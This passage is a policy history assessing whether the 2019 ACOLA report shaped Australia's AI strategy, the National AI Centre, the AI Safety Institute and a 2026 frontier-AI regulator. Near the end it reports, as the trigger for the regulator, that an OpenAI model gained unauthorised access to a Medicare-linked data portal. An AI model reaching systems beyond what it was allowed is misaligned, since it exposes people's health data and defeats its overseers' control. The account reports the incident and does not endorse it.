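2. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission had suggested in December 2018 that a regulator should monitor the algorithms of digital platforms, and that an ombudsman could handle complaints.
3. The United Kingdom was setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it had announced in November 2017.

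ACOLA is not among the precedents, and could hardly have been, because its October 2018 submission did not propose any body. The submission set out to elaborate on the study's key findings. It addresses the subjects of the first five findings in the eventual report, but not the sixth, which concerns the independent AI body.

The white paper came out between the submission and the report. Davis and colleagues thanked Finkel, Bell and Walsh for peer review and advice, so at least two members of the expert working group had a chance to see the Commission's thinking before they finished their own report. Davis and colleagues suggested that the organisation might write standards, monitor compliance, impose fines and rule on complaints, which is close to the list of regulatory functions in the ACOLA report. Like Walsh and colleagues, they left open whether the government should create a new organisation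 or use an existing one. The ACOLA report also credited the Commission with the idea of "responsible innovation".

This makes it more likely that ACOLA took the idea from the Commission than the other way round, but it doesn't prove it. ACOLA may have left an unfinished proposal out of a short submission, or the expert working group may have been following the same British example.

There is little sign that the ACOLA report influenced what the Commission did with the idea after July 2019. The Commission moved away from the sort of regulator that Walsh and colleagues had partly described. In the discussion paper, the AI Safety Commissioner would build up the expertise of existing regulators, monitor how Australians used AI and provide policy advice. The final report's summary gives the office a similar role, with guidance for government agencies and companies. Neither mentions the fines or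 complaint rulings that the white paper had considered. The office also doesn't resemble the research institute in the other version of ACOLA's proposal.

In its 2020 submission, ACOLA welcomed the Commission's proposals in general and commented on education, certification, human rights impact assessments and "regulatory sandboxes", which let organisations test systems before wider use. It did not claim credit for the proposals. It also did not mention the AI Safety Commissioner, even though its own report had proposed a national AI body nine months earlier.

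### After the final report

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021) announced the final report and described it as a call for "far-reaching changes" by governments and companies. Press coverage such as iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition* led with the moratorium and the AI Safety Commissioner, the two proposals that drew least on ACOLA's work.

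On 18 June 2021, within weeks of the release, the government announced its A$124 million AI Action Plan. Mondaq's *Unpacking the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations for AI regulation* describes the plan's aims as supporting the private sector, attracting and developing AI talent, and applying AI to national problems. These aims mostly concern developing and adopting AI, whereas the Commission had asked for legal safeguards on its use. When the government later consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, the Commission's submission had a section headed "AI Commissioner".

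## Did Australia adopt the national strategy and independent AI body that the report proposed?

Australia has had a national AI strategy since 2021, and in November 2026 the government announced an AI regulator. Both broadly match what ACOLA proposed, but there is little reason to think its report led to either. The 2021 strategy drew mainly on Data61's work. The regulator followed a security breach involving a kind of AI that ACOLA's expert working group had barely considered.

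ACOLA thought its report had done more than this. In ACOLA's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), chief executive Ryan Winn wrote that the AI report had "gone on to underpin and inform numerous government initiatives and activities". He named none of them. He was reviewing the year to June 2020, so he can hardly have meant the AI Action Plan of 2021. If the report already underpinned numerous initiatives, we would expect to see it in the paper that the industry department issued a few months later, when it began planning a national strategy.

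### The strategy and its sources

The industry department, then called the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources (2020), released that paper in October 2020 as *An AI Action Plan for all Australians*. The paper does not mention ACOLA or its report, even in the section that reviews the government's earlier work on AI. That section lists three reports written to inform policy: Data61's AI Roadmap, Data61's discussion paper on ethics, and Standards Australia's roadmap.

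The 2018 budget package had paid for those three reports and not for ACOLA's, which may explain why the department left ACOLA's out. But the department had helped to fund ACOLA's report, which was already finished, and it did mention the Human Rights Commission's unfinished report.

The department named Genevieve Bell and Toby Walsh, who were both involved in the report, among Australia's first five nominees to the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum that Australia had joined that July. The nominations show that officials valued their expertise, but not whether they used the report.

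*Australia's AI Action Plan* followed in June 2021 (Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, 2021). It did not mention ACOLA in its text or among its 13 references. It did cite Data61's AI Roadmap for a definition of AI, an estimate of how many AI specialists industry would need, and examples of national problems that AI could help to solve. One of the new grant programs was to choose its projects partly from the roadmap's areas of specialisation. ACOLA had also wanted a strategy to identify areas of opportunity, but the department credited Data61's roadmap for the areas it used.

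The department also said it had drawn on nearly 90 public submissions, a series of workshops and a national AI summit called Techtonic. ACOLA had been asking for a national summit since October 2018, and the government held Techtonic in November 2019, less than four months after the ACOLA report came out. However, Techtonic had little in common with the summit ACOLA wanted except the format. ACOLA wanted a summit to agree on goals and limits for AI, while Techtonic brought together more than 100 experts and launched the AI Roadmap. In the Action Plan, the department described such forums as a way to promote AI's benefits and uses.

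### The Action Plan against the five key actions

The department organised the Action Plan into four focus areas:

1. Helping businesses to develop and adopt AI.
2. Training and attracting AI specialists.
3. Using AI to solve national problems.
4. Making Australia a leader in responsible and inclusive AI.

The Action Plan committed $124.1 million in new money: $53.8 million for the National AI Centre and four smaller "capability centres", $33.7 million for AI projects on national problems, $24.7 million for scholarships and $12 million for regional grants. Allowing for rounding, these four programs account for the whole sum, so none of it was for the fourth focus area, responsible AI. The department did expect the regional grants to build trust in AI as well as pay for projects. But the AI-specific measures it listed under responsible AI, such as publishing case studies on the AI Ethics Principles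 and attending international forums, had no funding. It also listed a $42.4 million scholarship program for women there, but this covered science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a whole and was separate from the $124.1 million. ACOLA had wanted a national strategy to examine the ethical, legal and social risks of AI, and the Action Plan did very little of this.

The table compares the plan with the five key actions that the expert working group had suggested for a strategy.

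| ACOLA's key action | Closest measure in the AI Action Plan | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms for public education | Outreach to promote the benefits of AI | Weak. ACOLA also wanted the public to understand the risks. |
| Guidance on procurement | A way for agencies to buy AI products after piloting them; advice for small businesses on adopting AI | Weak. Neither is guidance on how to buy AI. |
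| Responsive regulation | A review of the Privacy Act and new rules for sharing public data | Partial. The department relied on existing law but planned almost nothing specific to AI. |
| Interdisciplinary design requirements | None, though the department wanted a more diverse AI workforce | No match. |
| Research and skills | Scholarships, research grants and joint projects with industry | Close. |

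The only close match is on research and skills, which almost every national AI strategy includes, and even there the emphasis differs. ACOLA wanted investment in core science as well as its applications, and skills from the humanities as well as the sciences. The department wanted at least 234 "job-ready" AI specialists and said a key focus of its new centres would be commercialising Australian research.

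The partial match on regulation, the Privacy Act review, has another source. The department described the review as part of the government's response to an inquiry into digital platforms by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Procurement guidance, which would have been the best sign of ACOLA's influence, is missing. Officials working from ACOLA's list would probably have kept more of it than the one item they were likely to include anyway.

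### What the critics wanted

Critics of the 2020 discussion paper asked for some of what the Action Plan later lacked. The Law Council of Australia, the country's peak body for lawyers, called for a "more ambitious and strategic approach" based on analysis across the whole of government, according to the summary of its submission in *An AI Action Plan for All Australians*. It wanted a regulatory framework for AI that ranged from self-regulation to legislation, depending on the risk, and thought a central agency might be best placed to coordinate the work. The Allens Hub's *Submission*, from a group of legal academics, similarly treated law reform as an important part of any national AI plan. The group also complained that it had too little time to say more. Submissions closed on 27 November, about a month after they opened, according to Sadler's *Govt seeks input on looming AI action plan*.

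Like ACOLA, these critics wanted a strategy that dealt with legal and social risks. The department could therefore have got this advice from several sources, and it mostly didn't follow it. It promised "clear, proportionate and fit-for-purpose" regulation and said the government would consider the Human Rights Commission's recently released report.

The Australian Academy of Technology and Engineering (ATSE), one of ACOLA's own member academies, introduced its submission, *Australia's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, as building on its response to the 2019 ethics framework and on the AI Roadmap. It did not present its comments as building on the ACOLA report, which was only 15 months old. This makes it less surprising that the department left the report out.

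### Was the National AI Centre the body ACOLA wanted?

The National AI Centre is the part of the Action Plan that most resembles the independent AI body ACOLA proposed. The department asked it to coordinate Australia's AI expertise and help small and medium-sized businesses overcome barriers to using AI. It would also bring researchers and companies together, attract investment, and keep the work of the four capability centres aligned. Each capability centre would specialise in an application such as robotics and offer small businesses advice, training and access to equipment.

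The government placed the National AI Centre inside Data61, which the expert working group had named as a possible home for the independent body it had proposed. ACOLA also wanted to bring government, academia and industry together, and the Centre was meant to do roughly the same.

But ACOLA had described a body that was part regulator and part research institute, and the Centre was neither. It had no power to make rules, monitor companies, enforce standards or settle disputes. It was not set up to run long-term interdisciplinary research or develop ethical frameworks, which the working group had included in its sixth key finding. The government kept responsibility for the AI Ethics Principles and international negotiations. The Centre was also not independently led in any strong sense, since it was a unit of a government agency with a mission to increase the use of AI. That mission would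 also make it an awkward choice to oversee the technology.

The Centre became less independent, and so less like the body ACOLA proposed, when it later moved from Data61 into the industry department. Data61 is part of CSIRO, a government agency with its own board, whereas a department answers directly to its minister.

The idea for the Centre more likely came from the AI Roadmap, in which Data61 argued for connecting existing expertise through "ecosystems" rather than building entirely new institutions. The department used the same language in the Action Plan, saying the Centre would help to lay the foundations for "an Australian AI and digital ecosystem". It cited a 2021 report from Industry Innovation and Science Australia, a government advisory board, to support the case for a coordinated ecosystem. The Centre, as a coordinating office inside Data61, fits this approach well. The 2020 discussion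 paper had not proposed a national centre, so the idea may also have come from one of the submissions.

### ACOLA's second report on AI

ACOLA continued to advise the government. In early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, wanted advice on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The National Science and Technology Council, which had also commissioned the 2019 report, ordered a rapid study, which ACOLA convened with three of its academies. The resulting *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* by Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023) was delivered that March. Bell was the only one of the four lead authors who had also been in the expert working group for the 2019 report.

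The council asked about the opportunities and risks of large language models, and of similar models that also handle images or sound, over the next two, five and ten years. It also asked how comparable countries had responded. The 2019 report could not have answered either question, because Walsh and colleagues had written about narrow systems. The government needed new advice less than four years later, which suggests that the old report was little help to officials on the technology that now concerned them.

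In June 2023 the government released a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. ACOLA's media statement welcoming it described the generative AI report as independent work "that informs the Government's thinking". This is again ACOLA's account of its own influence, but it is more believable than Winn's because a minister had requested the report to answer particular questions. It is unclear how far later government papers relied on it. Any effect it had is evidence about ACOLA's role as an adviser, not about the 2019 proposals. The Chief Scientist's council presumably thought well of the earlier work, since it returned to ACOLA, but it could have done so without adopting any of that work.

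### The 2025 plan and the AI Safety Institute

The government announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. According to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*, it would evaluate new AI technologies, monitor risks and harms, work with existing regulators, and give guidance to companies and public agencies. The minister, Tim Ayres, justified it mainly on economic grounds, saying that AI could revitalise industry and boost productivity if people adopted it "properly and safely".

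The institute comes a little closer to ACOLA's proposal than the National AI Centre does, since its main job is safety, but it advises regulators rather than being one. The Australian Government said the institute would complement existing law, help Australia meet its commitments under international safety agreements, and join an international network of AI safety institutes. The similar bodies that other countries had already set up are a much more likely model for it than a six-year-old Australian report. Within Australia, the AI Safety Commissioner that the Human Rights Commission proposed, which was also meant to support existing regulators, is a closer match than ACOLA's proposal.

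A week later the government released its National AI Plan. In its response to a Senate committee on adopting AI, the Australian Government (2026) described the plan as a "coordinated, whole-of-system approach" with three goals, each with three areas of action. The plan's stated aim was for people in every region, industry and community to benefit from AI. It was closer than the 2021 plan to the broad national strategy that ACOLA and the Law Council had wanted.

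The government also decided against a separate AI law and said existing laws would cover the technology, according to The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025). ACOLA had advised governments to apply existing frameworks and change them only where necessary, so this may be the closest that official policy has come to the report. But Data61 had given almost the same advice before ACOLA did, and companies had been saying similar things for years. The position also suited a government that wanted to emphasise AI's economic benefits. Even if the National AI Plan cites ACOLA in its notes, that would be weak evidence that such a widely held view came from the 2019 report.

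### The July 2026 framework

On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national framework in a speech at the University of Sydney. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. Much of the detail was about large data centres. The standards would govern where companies could build them, and would require companies to put at least as much energy into the grid as the centres took out and to pay for any extra water infrastructure. Albanese also promised that companies would not be able to train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the creators' control.

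Albanese's reasons had little to do with ACOLA's. He argued that Australia had a chance to set terms before AI companies built there, because they needed its land and energy. He thought the world had acted too late on social media and wanted to avoid repeating that mistake. He also wanted to attract investment and avoid depending on foreign monopolies. He cited Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, the National Defence Strategy and new government research on jobs, but not ACOLA.

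He also created an Office of AI in his own department, effective that day. He said the government had until then responded to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and now needed the sort of coordination it had developed for civil aviation and genetics. The Prime Minister's department had helped to fund the ACOLA report, so it at least had access to the group's ideas about coordination. But an office that reports to the Prime Minister is close to the opposite of an independently led body, and looks more like the central agency that the Law Council had suggested in response to the 2020 discussion paper.

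### A regulator after the Medicare breach

The government changed its position on regulation four months later. On 10 November 2026, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for companies developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, and a regulator to enforce them. As Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported, companies operating in Australia will have to:

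- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- notify the government quickly of any incidents.

The regulator will be able to impose significant penalties on companies that fail to comply.

The reason for this is much better documented than the reasons for the earlier measures. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. After OpenAI reported the breach, the government commissioned a rapid review in September. The reviewers made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, and consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. The government accepted all 18 and released them on the day it announced the regulator. White, in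 *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the measures as the government's response to the breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also pointed to wider unease after a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The timing supports this explanation. The government announced a regulator more than seven years after ACOLA's proposal for a body with regulatory powers became public, but within two months of commissioning a review of the breach. In late 2025, it was still relying on existing law.

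The ACOLA report could still have helped indirectly. Officials who suddenly needed a regulator could have turned to older proposals, and the report had listed rule making, monitoring and enforcement among the possible functions of its proposed body. But the Human Rights Commission's 2019 white paper had listed them too, and the new rules are for frontier developers, whose models are not the narrow systems the ACOLA report discussed.

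The new regulator is nevertheless the closest Australia has come to the stronger version of ACOLA's proposal. The government has yet to pass the legislation that will determine how independent the regulator is from ministers.
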